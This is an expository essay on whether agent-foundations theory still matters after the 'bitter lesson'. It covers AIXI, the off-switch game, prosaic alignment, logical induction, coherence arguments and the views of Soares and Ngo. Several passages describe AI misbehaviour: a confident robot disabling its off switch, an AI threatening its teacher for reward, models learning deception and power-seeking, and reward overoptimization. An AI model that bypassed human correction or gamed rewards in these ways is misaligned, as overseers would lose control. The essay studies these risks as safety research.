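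Approximations that needed less computation did better. By 2011 a program called MC-AIXI-CTW had learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. It used a tree search of the kind that had recently succeeded in Go. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games this way, and thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might do it. DeepMind did this with neural networks instead, first in its Atari system and later in MuZero.

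*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report Hutter co-wrote, concedes that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build an engine. It also suggests that training a large network to predict internet text can count as a limited approximation of AIXI's learning, to which developers could add planning. If so, AIXI describes a limit that general methods approach, and the bitter lesson would favour it as a description of that limit but rule it out as a design to build from. The report calls these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

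Two features limit AIXI's usefulness for studying safety. It maximizes a reward signal that arrives from outside, which need not match what people want. Hutter himself asks whether an AIXI robot would threaten its teacher to get more reward. AIXI is also not part of the world it models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments that a program can compute or approximate from below, and no program can do either for AIXI itself. If the environment contains another AIXI, none of the agent's hypotheses is correct. For the same reason, it can't represent itself as a physical machine that somebody might rewrite or unplug. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory addresses both gaps.

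### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that can change its own program, or build a better one, has to decide whether to trust the result. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Genewein and colleagues list as an alternative to AIXI, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility.

An agent that relies on proof has difficulty trusting a successor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that it can prove anyway. The agent would therefore have to prove each of its successor's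 actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor. It could trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main centre of agent foundations research, called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

Developers already use language models to help build the next models, so the question of trust matters in practice. But language models do not choose their actions by proving theorems in a fixed system, so neither the obstacle in this form nor a solution to it applies to them.

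### Assistance games and the off switch

Assistance games drop the assumption that the agent knows its goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines one as a game between a human and a robot who receive identical rewards. The reward function has a parameter θ that only the human observes, though both know its prior distribution. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so designers don't need to add either as a separate goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this basic setup.

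The off-switch game is a small assistance game. The robot can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when the robot has an incentive to wait rather than disable the switch.

A hypothetical robot is considering throwing out the papers on a desk. It believes there is a 70% chance that they are junk, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to their owner, and a 30% chance that she needs them, in which case throwing them out is worth −20 to her.

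| Robot's choice | Junk (70%) | Needed (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out at once | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | +7 |

Waiting is better by 6, because the owner knows which case is real and will stop the robot only when that is better for her. The robot treats her decision to switch it off as evidence about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

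The result depends on how often the owner makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which beats acting at once as long as e is below about 46%. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the papers are junk, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting wins only if e is below about 2%. This robot does better by bypassing an owner who errs once in forty decisions. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, even for an owner who never errs.

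Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off when they model human mistakes more realistically, with people erring more often when little is at stake. Deference is not always right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer her an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

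These results depend on numbers the designer controls. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes that Nature draws the action's value from a probability distribution known to both players. The designer also supplies a model of how people err, which in the 2016 analysis is a formula with a single adjustable number. Sutton's warning about simple accounts of minds applies to this formula. If real people err in ways it does not allow, the robot will misread them, and more compute with the same formula will not correct the error.

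### The argument in steps

The case against relying on designed agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most capable AI systems come from general learning methods, not from designs in which people assign a function to each part.
2. Systems that come from general learning have no labelled slot where designers could write in a goal or read one off.
3. A guarantee proved for a designed agent carries over to another system only if that system has the slot to which the proof refers.
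4. So guarantees proved for designed agents do not transfer to the most capable AI systems.

The history of chess, vision and language supports the first premise, but only as evidence about performance. The engineers whose methods lost were trying to win games or recognise pictures, and none was trying to prove that a system would accept correction.

The second premise is true of language models. Their developers do write reward functions for reinforcement learning, but training uses the rewards to adjust the parameters, and the finished network need not contain any of those functions. Networks with different goals could earn the same reward in training and act differently afterwards. But general learning does not always remove the slots that designers create for a world model, a planner and a goal. AlphaZero had the rules of the game as its world model, a tree search as its planner, and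 the result of the game as its goal. MuZero learned its world model, but its designers had still reserved a slot for one. A slot for the goal would be hardest to fill in the systems that lack one, because nobody can write a test for human welfare like the few lines of code that determine who has won at chess.

The third premise is the weakest. A theorem applies to any system that meets its assumptions, even if nobody has identified which parts of the system correspond to its terms. The off-switch theorem assumes a robot that chooses what it expects to be best for the human and is unsure what that is. A trained network might behave exactly or nearly this way without anyone designing it to. Whether training tends to produce such networks is an empirical question, and theorists also have other replies.

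A more modest conclusion still holds, which is that we can't assume a designed agent's guarantee transfers to a language model. It is also hard to check whether it does, because the model has no labelled slot for its confidence. In the example, a robot that was 70% sure deferred to a fairly careless owner, while one that was 99% sure bypassed a careful owner. A language model's developer can't look up or change its confidence as reliably as the robot's designer can.

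### Prosaic alignment

In 2016, three years before Sutton's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what researchers should do if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly what humans can) without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called such a system prosaic AGI, and aligning it prosaic alignment. He thought the chance of prosaic AGI was more than 10%, partly because learning algorithms with plenty of compute and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required understanding how to think.

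He saw a problem with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate. A system trained to maximise a company's profit might learn to sell better products, but also to influence governments or extort the company's rivals. Nobody had a ready way to train a system to do what people actually wanted.

Christiano also argued that researchers shouldn't wait until they know what powerful AI looks like. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on some unknown detail, and researchers bet on the most likely possibility, which has a 25% chance of being right. Waiting would make their work at most four times as productive. He also replied that nobody had a rigorous argument that prosaic AGI was impossible to align, and that a convincing one would be valuable because it would strengthen the case for coordination between developers.

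Christiano's forecast has held up well. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research, says the intuition behind prosaic AGI has been vindicated, since AI has come much closer to general intelligence without fundamental discoveries about what intelligence is. It adds that his framing left out the possibility that people could use an understanding of intelligence to align a neural network, even if they had built the network without that understanding.

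The same history suggests that alignment research on the systems companies are building can speed up AI development. At OpenAI, Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer and the language model then trains to score well on it. This partly solved the problem of needing rewards that a computer can calculate. It also made language models much more useful. Raters preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. *What just happened?* argues that such work helped to accelerate AI, though Christiano thinks RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success. Any alignment method that works on general learning systems carries this risk, whereas a theorem about proof-based agents carries little of it.

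### Safety methods that improve with compute

Another response is to apply Sutton's standard for AI methods to safety methods. In *The Sweet Lesson*, the researcher Jesse Hoogland (2025) argues that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute. Yang and colleagues used the phrase "sweet lesson" to make a different point.

His examples include debate, deliberative alignment and Scientist AI. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and a longer and deeper debate should give people more confidence that the protocol rewards honesty. In deliberative alignment, a model reasons about written principles before it answers, so more reasoning should make its answers safer. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a system that would estimate how likely an action is to cause catastrophic harm. Bengio and his colleagues say that its estimates converge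 to the correct prediction with more compute, so a developer could use it as a guardrail and make it more reliable by running it longer.

Improvement with compute is valuable only if the method converges on something safe. A debate protocol might converge on whichever argument most impresses the judge. Its error would then have a floor that more compute couldn't lower, as with the slightly false structure in the invented example. A reader of Hoogland's post gave RLHF as a real example. As training against a reward model continues, the predicted reward keeps rising, but the true quality of the answers eventually falls. A larger reward model narrows this gap. Whether extra compute helps safety therefore depends on which part of the system receives it, and on whether safety improves as fast as the abilities it has to control.

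Following a suggestion by Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, Hoogland wants theorists to work out what a training procedure converges to when compute and data are plentiful, and experimenters to check whether real systems meet the conditions. For deliberative alignment, theorists would ask whether the model that training favours has absorbed the principles or only learned simple rules of thumb that imitate them. For debate, they would ask whether models trained on the game's outcomes reach the equilibrium that makes honesty the best strategy. For Scientist AI, they would ask whether the computation provably approaches the right probabilities, and how quickly.

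Agent foundations also studies ideal limits, such as AIXI, but its researchers usually derive the ideal from a list of properties that a rational agent ought to have. Hoogland would start from the training procedures that laboratories use, now that people roughly know what kind of system AGI might be. His proposal avoids the third premise's problem, because a theorem about a training procedure is about the systems that the procedure produces. But the mathematics of real training is much less tidy than that of an invented agent, and actual training may stop far from the limit. Hoogland thinks researchers probably need both kinds of theory, since rapid scaling could bring systems close to the ideal limits before anyone has understood them.

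### Putting the goal into the training data

Roger Dearnaley (2024) applies the lesson more literally in *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*. Language models learn deception and power-seeking from human writing. Later training makes such behaviour rare but does not remove it, and Dearnaley cites a mathematical result that a suitable prompt can bring back any behaviour the model is still capable of. He would rather use fewer training stages and more data, and build alignment into the data from the start.

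Dearnaley rejects the simplest version, in which every character in an artificial training set would care above all about the well-being of humanity. A model trained only on such characters would not understand real people, and might react badly when it learned what they are like.

He therefore adds what he considers the minimum complexity. The training data would show humans as they are, alongside AI characters that always act for humanity's collective well-being. Markers in the text would show where an AI character's part begins and ends, with a separate pair around its quotations of humans. During use, the software would start the finished model in the AI role and stop it if it started to leave that role. The model could still predict a robber's next sentence, but only as a quotation that the AI character would cut short or criticise where necessary.

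Dearnaley's main evidence is the study *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. By his account, it found that editing the whole training set worked dramatically better than the other methods tested, and that labelling bad behaviour worked better than deleting it. He acknowledges that the study's models and problems were far simpler than the ones he writes about. Researchers have since tested smaller versions of the idea.

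The text would be very expensive, but not absurdly so. He assumes an AGI would need up to a quadrillion tokens of training text, or about ten billion books. Human authors would charge $100 trillion at $10,000 a book. Language models could write and check the text in about ten passes for $37.5 billion, compared with his estimate of about $100 billion for the training run itself. The $37.5 billion assumes that a quarter of the work is writing, at $7.50 per million tokens, and the rest is reading, at $2.50, for an average of $3.75.

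Dearnaley suggests having several models check one another to catch the remaining failures. If each slips into human motives 1% of the time, at least two out of three would do so at once only 0.03% of the time. The calculation assumes that the models fail independently, which he notes might not be true. Models trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes.

Brooks's objection to Sutton also applies to this plan. Somebody has to decide what acting for humanity's well-being looks like in billions of passages, including hard cases such as whether an AI may lie for a good cause. The designers' theory of what is good has moved from a utility function into the examples. That may be an improvement, since examples can convey judgements that nobody could write as a formula, but a consistent error in the examples would train a consistent error into the model. The markers restore a kind of labelled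 slot, because they show which role the model is playing, but they do not guarantee that its motives match the role.

The plan also conflicts with the off-switch analysis. Dearnaley's model would pursue one fixed goal, and it would let people shut it down only if they first convinced it that it was faulty and that the fault endangered humanity. He considers this desirable, but in the off-switch analysis, a robot that is sure of its goal and doubts the judgement of the person at the switch does better by not waiting for that person's decision. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model would behave this way, but it identifies a risk in the proposal. Dearnaley says that developers who want more deference could add examples of it to the data, though he worries that a second goal would sometimes conflict with the first.

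## The case for a theory of agents despite the bitter lesson

The off-switch theorem exposed a weakness in Dearnaley's plan for aligning language models, although it proves nothing about the models themselves. Defenders of agent foundations mostly have this kind of use in mind. They want a theory of agents because developers without one may not know what could go wrong with the systems they build. Few defenders now expect anyone to build a capable AI from the formula for an ideal agent.

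### Mechanics before rockets

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI gave the best-known defence in his 2018 fictional dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. In its imaginary world, people want to send a rocket to the Moon, but nobody has discovered Newton's mechanics. A researcher explains that her institute doesn't know where to point a rocket to reach the Moon, even with perfect engines and no wind. It therefore studies the easier problem of how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Her visitor can't see what cannonballs have to do with rockets, but the researcher thinks that people who can't solve the easier problem don't yet understand the harder one.

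In the real world, the answer to the easy case is that the cannonball stays up if it falls towards the Earth exactly as fast as the ground curves away beneath it, which happens when v²/R = g. With the Earth's radius R at 6,371 km and gravity g at 9.8 metres per second squared, the speed v is about 7.9 km per second. The Earth is not perfectly round or airless, but satellites in low orbit travel at close to this speed.

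*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an essay on MIRI's research, uses the same comparison to distinguish three kinds of work. Some people have to get the rocket off the ground safely, and others have to choose a landing zone. Alignment research is the technical work of reaching that zone, which takes more than carefully pointing the rocket's nose at it. By analogy, someone could decide which goals an AI should have and still not know how to make it pursue them.

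In 2015 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, said the institute's research was guided by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler" (quoted in *What just happened?*). Chess shows why someone might ask this. Claude Shannon pointed out in 1950 that an infinitely fast computer could play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game. After that, researchers knew what a practical program had to approximate. MIRI's researchers thought alignment had not reached this stage, because nobody could write a program that would safely pursue a complicated human goal, even with unlimited computing power.

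The chess example fits the bitter lesson surprisingly well. Shannon's ideal player contains no chess knowledge beyond the rules, and it works by search, the method that later won. So a theory this general is not the kind that lost. But another 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and its engineers could not learn from the ideal which 8,000 features to put in the evaluation function.

The rocket comparison is weaker because it takes the disputed point for granted. Rockets obey a few short laws, and critics of agent foundations doubt that minds do. A rocket's destination is also separate from its engine, so engineers can improve the engine without changing the destination. A trained network may have no such separation between its goals and its capabilities.

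### Problems for an agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, sets out the problems that this research is meant to solve. Demski and Garrabrant compare an agent with someone playing a video game. The player sits outside the game, can hold a complete model of it in his head, and affects it only by pressing buttons. A real agent is a part of the world it acts on, and this makes four things harder:

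- **Decision theory.** The agent has to compare its possible actions, although it will take only one of them and may be able to predict which.
- **World models.** The agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself.
- **Delegation.** The agent may change itself or build a successor, and has to make something smarter than itself serve its goals.
- **Subsystems.** The agent consists of parts, which may end up working against one another.

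AIXI's inability to represent itself is a case of the world-model problem, and the Löbian obstacle is a case of the delegation problem. The decision problem is the least obvious of the four, but a small example makes it clear.

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program, and it decides by searching for proofs of what each choice leads to. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent proved S, it would take the $5. S would then be true, because the agent never takes the $10, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. So the agent can prove that if S is provable, S is true. Löb's theorem then implies that S is provable. An agent that finds this proof before any other takes the $5.

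An agent that can reason about its own program needs an account of what would happen if it did something it will not in fact do, and theorists have not agreed on one. A video-game player does not have this problem, because nothing in the game determines which button he presses.

Demski and Garrabrant's problems don't depend on how the agent is built, so the bitter lesson does not make them go away. A trained system, like a designed one, is smaller than its world and made of parts. But people are embedded agents too, and they take the $10 without any theory of counterfactuals. Evolution evidently found solutions good enough for most purposes, and training may too. The theory would then be useful mainly to developers, who have to predict how those solutions will behave in situations that training did not cover.

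### Logical induction

The best-known result of this programme concerns the world-model problem. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what she knows, which no real reasoner does. For example, the quadrillionth decimal digit of π is fixed, but someone who hasn't computed it can sensibly give a 10% probability to its being a 7. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four colleagues asked what makes such probabilities sensible.

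Their answer is based on an imaginary market in which every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The price of the share on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. A slow but reliable process publishes new theorems as it proves them. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, taking at most some fixed power of n steps on day n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices.

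Suppose the reasoner always prices "the next digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader who sells one share for each digit collects 30 cents and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so she gains about 20 cents a share on average. If she stakes only part of her money at a time and waits for earlier bets to be settled, her fortune grows without limit. This can't happen with a logical inductor, so its price must approach 10 cents if no fast method can predict the digits.

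Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can be a logical inductor. Their algorithm considers possible traders one by one, limits how much each can lose, and every day finds prices at which the traders considered so far can gain almost nothing. They also proved that the probabilities of every logical inductor converge to limits that obey the laws of probability, and that every logical inductor learns to recognise patterns of true statements long before the slow process proves them. By their proof, it also learns what its own probabilities are, as an agent that models itself would have to.

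These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because they hold only in the long run. No theorem gives a useful date by which the prices must be good, and a logical inductor could give absurd ones for the first billion days. "Eventually" is as vague here as it is in Sutton's essay. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The result covers only beliefs, so a logical inductor could be used in pursuit of any goal, and the result does not by itself determine how the agent should choose between the two notes.

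The algorithm is consistent with Sutton's rule against built-in knowledge, because it contains no theory of π and learns by trying every strategy it can enumerate. Like AIXItl, it needs far more computation than anyone can supply.

### Description and design

Defenders of a theory of agents can answer the bitter lesson by saying that the theory describes agents and does not prescribe how to build them, much as the equations of motion describe a rocket's flight without specifying how to build the rocket. On this view, a theorist studies an ideal reasoner to find limits that every reasoner faces and terms for stating the problem, and a laboratory's choice of transformers affects neither.

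The reply holds for most present work, but not for the whole history. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher who wrote *What just happened?*, believes MIRI once planned to build AGI itself, using agent foundations. Its researchers thought that systems built without a deep understanding of intelligence would probably be impossible to align. That plan relied on design, so the bitter lesson is good evidence against it.

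Calling the off-switch theorem descriptive does not defend it if no trained network comes close to meeting its assumptions, because a description has to be true of something. Defenders of a theory of agents therefore need some reason to think that capable systems, however they are produced, will resemble the agents in their theorems.

### What coherence requires

Coherence arguments are meant to provide that reason. They concern only an agent's choices, so they apply equally to a designed program, a trained network and a person.

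Suppose a company lets a program choose among three suppliers. The program compares their contracts two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Contract | Price | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

This reasonable-looking rule makes the program prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the program holds contract B and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers, a broker can sell it A, then C, then B again. After three swaps it has the contract it started with and $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump because the broker can repeat the cycle until the program runs out of money.

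No utility function can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and satisfies two further conditions on how it treats probabilities, then it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Defenders infer that training or competition will tend to remove exploitable habits, so capable systems will come to resemble the agents in the theory even if nobody gives them a utility function.

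The inference has gaps. The agent loses only if someone offers the trades, and a program that remembered its last three swaps could refuse the fourth. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has also pointed out that an agent can leave some pairs of options unranked and still avoid sure losses, for example by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a more damaging objection, that coherence by itself rules out no behaviour. A utility function can assign 1 to the complete history in which the purchasing program makes exactly the swaps it does make, and 0 to every other history. Under that function, the program maximises its utility perfectly even though it goes round in circles until its money runs out. Ten yes-or-no decisions can go 1,024 ways, and each sequence is the best one under some utility function. Even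 a robot that only twitches is coherent in this sense, so developers who know only that a system maximises some utility function can't infer whether it will resist being switched off.

The argument regains its force if the utility function may depend only on certain outcomes, such as which contract the company ends up with and how much money it has. Going round in circles is then plainly a mistake. But no coherence theorem supplies this extra assumption, which has to come from knowing what people train a system to do.

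Soares offers such an assumption. He expects AI systems powerful enough to endanger the world to care about outcomes, judged by their behaviour alone. His reason is that people are trying to build systems that can achieve very specific results, such as a cure for cancer, over long periods and despite surprises. This argument is more convincing than the money pump because it starts from what companies want to sell. It also makes the question one about training, which experiments can help to answer.

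### Soares: the lost understanding is the danger

Soares made this argument in 2023 in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, which begins by conceding the bitter lesson. He writes that AI researchers once tried and failed to develop a working theory of cognition, and that the leading developers have since accepted the lesson and no longer aim to understand minds. He is worried because the lesson suggests that the fastest way to more powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work. He does not think it shows that there is nothing to understand.

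Soares agrees with Sutton that the contents of minds are not elegant. He expects the inside of a language model to be a mass of coincidences and hacks, like an old codebase or a large bureaucracy, and sees only a small chance that it will turn out simple and well designed. He uses human evolution as an example of how training shapes goals. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it gave people a complicated set of tastes, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted, rather than a desire to spread their genes.

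His three obstacles explain why he thinks this ignorance is so dangerous. One is that people who understand an AI well enough to direct it also learn how to make it more capable. A tangled system is inefficient, so whoever untangles it will probably find ways to improve its performance before learning how to align it.

Another obstacle is that without a mature science, officials can't tell a real solution from a false one. Soares imagines a regulator listening to one team that says its model rarely uses bad words, another whose tests show that the model can't yet deceive people, and a third that plans to have AIs watch one another. He says better evidence would come from researchers who could write by hand small programs that do part of what a trained network does, or predict a network's strange failures before anyone observed them. Several teams with such abilities might then propose competing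 theories that a regulator could compare.

The last obstacle is that a theory of cognition would have to work the first time it mattered. Soares compares testing an AI in a laboratory to making a man the mock dictator of a town before giving him a country. He may behave well while his neighbours can still throw him out, but that is little evidence of what he will do when he commands an army. Developers could use a theory of how the AI thinks to predict how its behaviour would change once it had power, but they would be relying on a new theory in conditions where they had not tested it.

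Newton's mechanics shows how badly this can go. Ignoring relativity when calculating the momentum of a satellite in low orbit causes an error of less than one part in a billion. At half the speed of light, the true momentum is 15% larger than Newton's formula gives. Before Einstein, astronomers had only small hints that anything was wrong, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Soares concludes that people should give a dangerous AI the most modest task that would help, just as someone who knew only Newton's laws should stick to satellites.

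These obstacles are a strong reason to think theory is necessary, but a much weaker reason to think pursuing it will help, because a successful theory of agents could make matters worse if understanding speeds up capabilities first. Soares accepts this. He would rather stop development entirely and look for another route, such as uploading human minds to computers. He treats making AI a science again as a fallback that is safe only if something prevents its misuse in the meantime.

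A reader cited the Wright brothers in reply. In this reader's view, they mostly worked on making better gliders, though some people present them as having solved steering before they added power. When they found that the published figures for wings were wrong, they collected their own, and they solved the problem of control once they had a good enough glider. A theorist of the time might have complained that their work had little to do with understanding flight.

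The history supports each side in part. The Wrights put control first. They used a kite to test a way of twisting the wings in 1899, and Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that balance and steering were the main problems left to solve. But they solved those problems by flying gliders hundreds of times, so people can put control first without getting it from theory, provided that the crashes are small. Soares thinks developers of very powerful AI will not be able to learn from repeated trials in this way.

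Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that reliable technology usually emerges from theoretical understanding, while modern AI has advanced largely through trial and error to improve performance. Steam power also began without much theory. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the work that founded thermodynamics until 1824. Science did contribute in between. James Watt knew the chemist Joseph Black and his research on heat, though Watt later denied that Black's theory had suggested his improved engine.

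Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues that engineers needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters. He wants a comparable theory of how training data shapes the structures inside a network. This programme fits the steam-engine history better than MIRI's does, because it starts from existing machines that theorists can measure. But the history can't settle whether the theory can be finished in time, because a boiler explosion killed only the people nearby and others could learn from it, whereas Soares fears a failure that would leave nobody to try again.

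### Ngo: understanding systems that nobody designed

Ngo, who published two posts on the history of alignment research in August 2026, accepts that Christiano was right about prosaic AGI. He defends agent foundations as a way to align such systems. He thinks Christiano and MIRI both overlooked this use because they saw understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned AGI from scratch.

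In *What just happened?* he traces the oversight to the idea that developers first build an AGI and then align it. In practice they would apply alignment methods throughout training, so a theory could influence a system even if its basic design did not come from theory. The name "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion. Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but the name can just as easily mean prosaic methods for aligning AI.

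Ngo's distinction answers the simplest argument that the bitter lesson makes agent theory useless. Medicine shows that the distinction makes sense, since nobody designed the human body and doctors still use physiology to treat it. But physiologists learned how the body works by cutting it open and experimenting on it, rather than by deriving it from properties that an ideal body ought to have. The medical comparison therefore supports interpretability at least as much as it supports agent foundations, and Ngo praises some of Anthropic's early interpretability work.

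Ngo's posts also attack what alignment research has become. *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to the first post, quotes his complaint that some current alignment research is "very similar to capabilities-maximizing research". He now judges research by whether it aims at deep scientific understanding and whether the people doing it have integrity. One reader replied that if new concepts drive progress, a good theory of agents would speed up capabilities too. Ngo called this an important gap in his argument he still had to bridge.

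MIRI responded to that risk by keeping its research private by default, and Ngo credits it for sacrificing prestige to do so. Secrecy limits the harm a discovery can do, but it also keeps outsiders from finding errors, which is a serious drawback in a field with few experiments to catch them.

### Can intelligence have a theory like those of physics?

Another reader of Ngo's first post shared his low opinion of current safety work but saw no reason to prefer agent foundations. This reader argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for "physics-like theories", so any theory of it will have to rest on absurdly simplified assumptions. To this reader, studying human intelligence more closely seemed more relevant.

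Ngo replied by asking whether anyone before Newton would have expected physics to have a law as simple and powerful as F = ma. He asked the same about evolution before Darwin, computation before Turing, and rational choice before expected utility theory. The greatest theories are so compact that almost nobody imagines beforehand that they could exist. People in a field without such a theory therefore find it hard to tell whether their subject is messy or only looks messy because they don't understand it. Ngo thinks it was a terrible bet in many fields to assume that the mess was real, though he grants that it wasn't in all of them.

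Pereira, Halevy and Norvig had used the same formula, F = ma, as an example of the kind of formula that language lacks. So far, they have been right about how to build language systems. Ngo could answer that they showed only that engineers can succeed without a compact theory.

His list is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose it from the successes. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortex rings in an invisible fluid. The theory was beautiful and attracted good mathematicians for about two decades, but it was false. An example closer to agents is the work of the psychologist Clark Hull, who tried in the 1940s to derive behaviour from equations, including one that multiplied habit strength by drive strength. He was among the most cited psychologists of his time, but his system had largely collapsed by the 1960s. A fair estimate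 of the odds of finding a short theory would count every field where capable people looked for one, including those where they failed. Nobody in the exchange tried to do this.

The successes on the list are also short theories of different kinds of things. Newton gave short laws of motion, but forecasters still need supercomputers to work out what those laws imply for tomorrow's weather. Turing described what any machine can compute but left open how mathematicians think. Expected utility theory describes how an ideal agent would choose, and economists have known since the 1950s that real people often choose otherwise. Darwin found a short account of the process that produces organisms, but the organisms themselves are still messy.

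All four are compatible with Sutton's view that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. They give some hope for a theory of learning, or of the limits that any reasoner faces, but alignment needs something more specific, a way to tell what a particular trained system will pursue. Soares's ice cream example shows that a general theory may not provide this. A scientist who fully understood natural selection, and knew that it rewarded only the spreading of genes, could not have predicted from this that people would like ice cream frozen and dislike it melted.

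Some of Ngo's other supporters in the exchange argued that hardly anyone has looked for a physics-like theory of intelligence, compared with the enormous effort put into deep learning. This is a good reason not to read much into the lack of results so far, but it isn't a reason to expect any. Progress is also likely to be slow because agent theorists mostly check their ideas against other theorems, whereas physicists could check theirs against falling bodies and planets.

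Ngo concedes that learning theorists long favoured cases where results were easy to prove. Agent foundations researchers may be tempted to do the same. One defender of the field explained that they mostly study ideal agents because the mathematics for realistic ones doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky's rocket researchers also started with the tractable case, which is often sensible. It becomes a problem when the work gives researchers no way to discover that they chose the wrong case.

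An early contributor to agent foundations called it an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy but said, more bluntly than the field's critics, that he saw little connection between it and the alignment of the AI systems now under development. His main result underlies work on programs that cooperate after proving from each other's code that the cooperation will be mutual. He has good reason to think well of the subject, so his doubt deserves some weight. A theorist could answer him by deriving a falsifiable prediction about trained networks and testing it.

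## Do trained systems develop the structure that agent theory describes?

Researchers have begun to test such predictions by looking for world models, planning and stable preferences in systems that nobody designed to have them.

The evidence bears on three claims that are easy to confuse: that the structure exists in a trained system, that people can find it, and that it matches the theory closely enough for a theorem to apply. A network might hold a plan in a form that nobody can decode. Even if people could decode the plan, it might not involve anything like the theory's sum of probabilities times utilities.

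### World models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof holds for any architecture and training method.

The environment has a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P, and a world model is a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities. The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of up to n subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. It counts as competent if its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, with δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 80% of the time. The theorem says that anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals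 can work out each probability with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof is a method for extracting the model from an agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Suppose someone wants to know how often a robot's push opens a sticky door. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn on a red lamp and then have the door open at most 60 times in the next 100 pushes, or turn on a blue lamp and then have the door open more than 60 times. The robot can't change how often a push works, so a competent robot turns on the lamp that goes with the more likely result. She repeats this with other numbers in place of 60. If the robot switches from blue to red when the number reaches about 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

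The table gives the largest possible error for an event that happens half the time.

| Depth of goals, n | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

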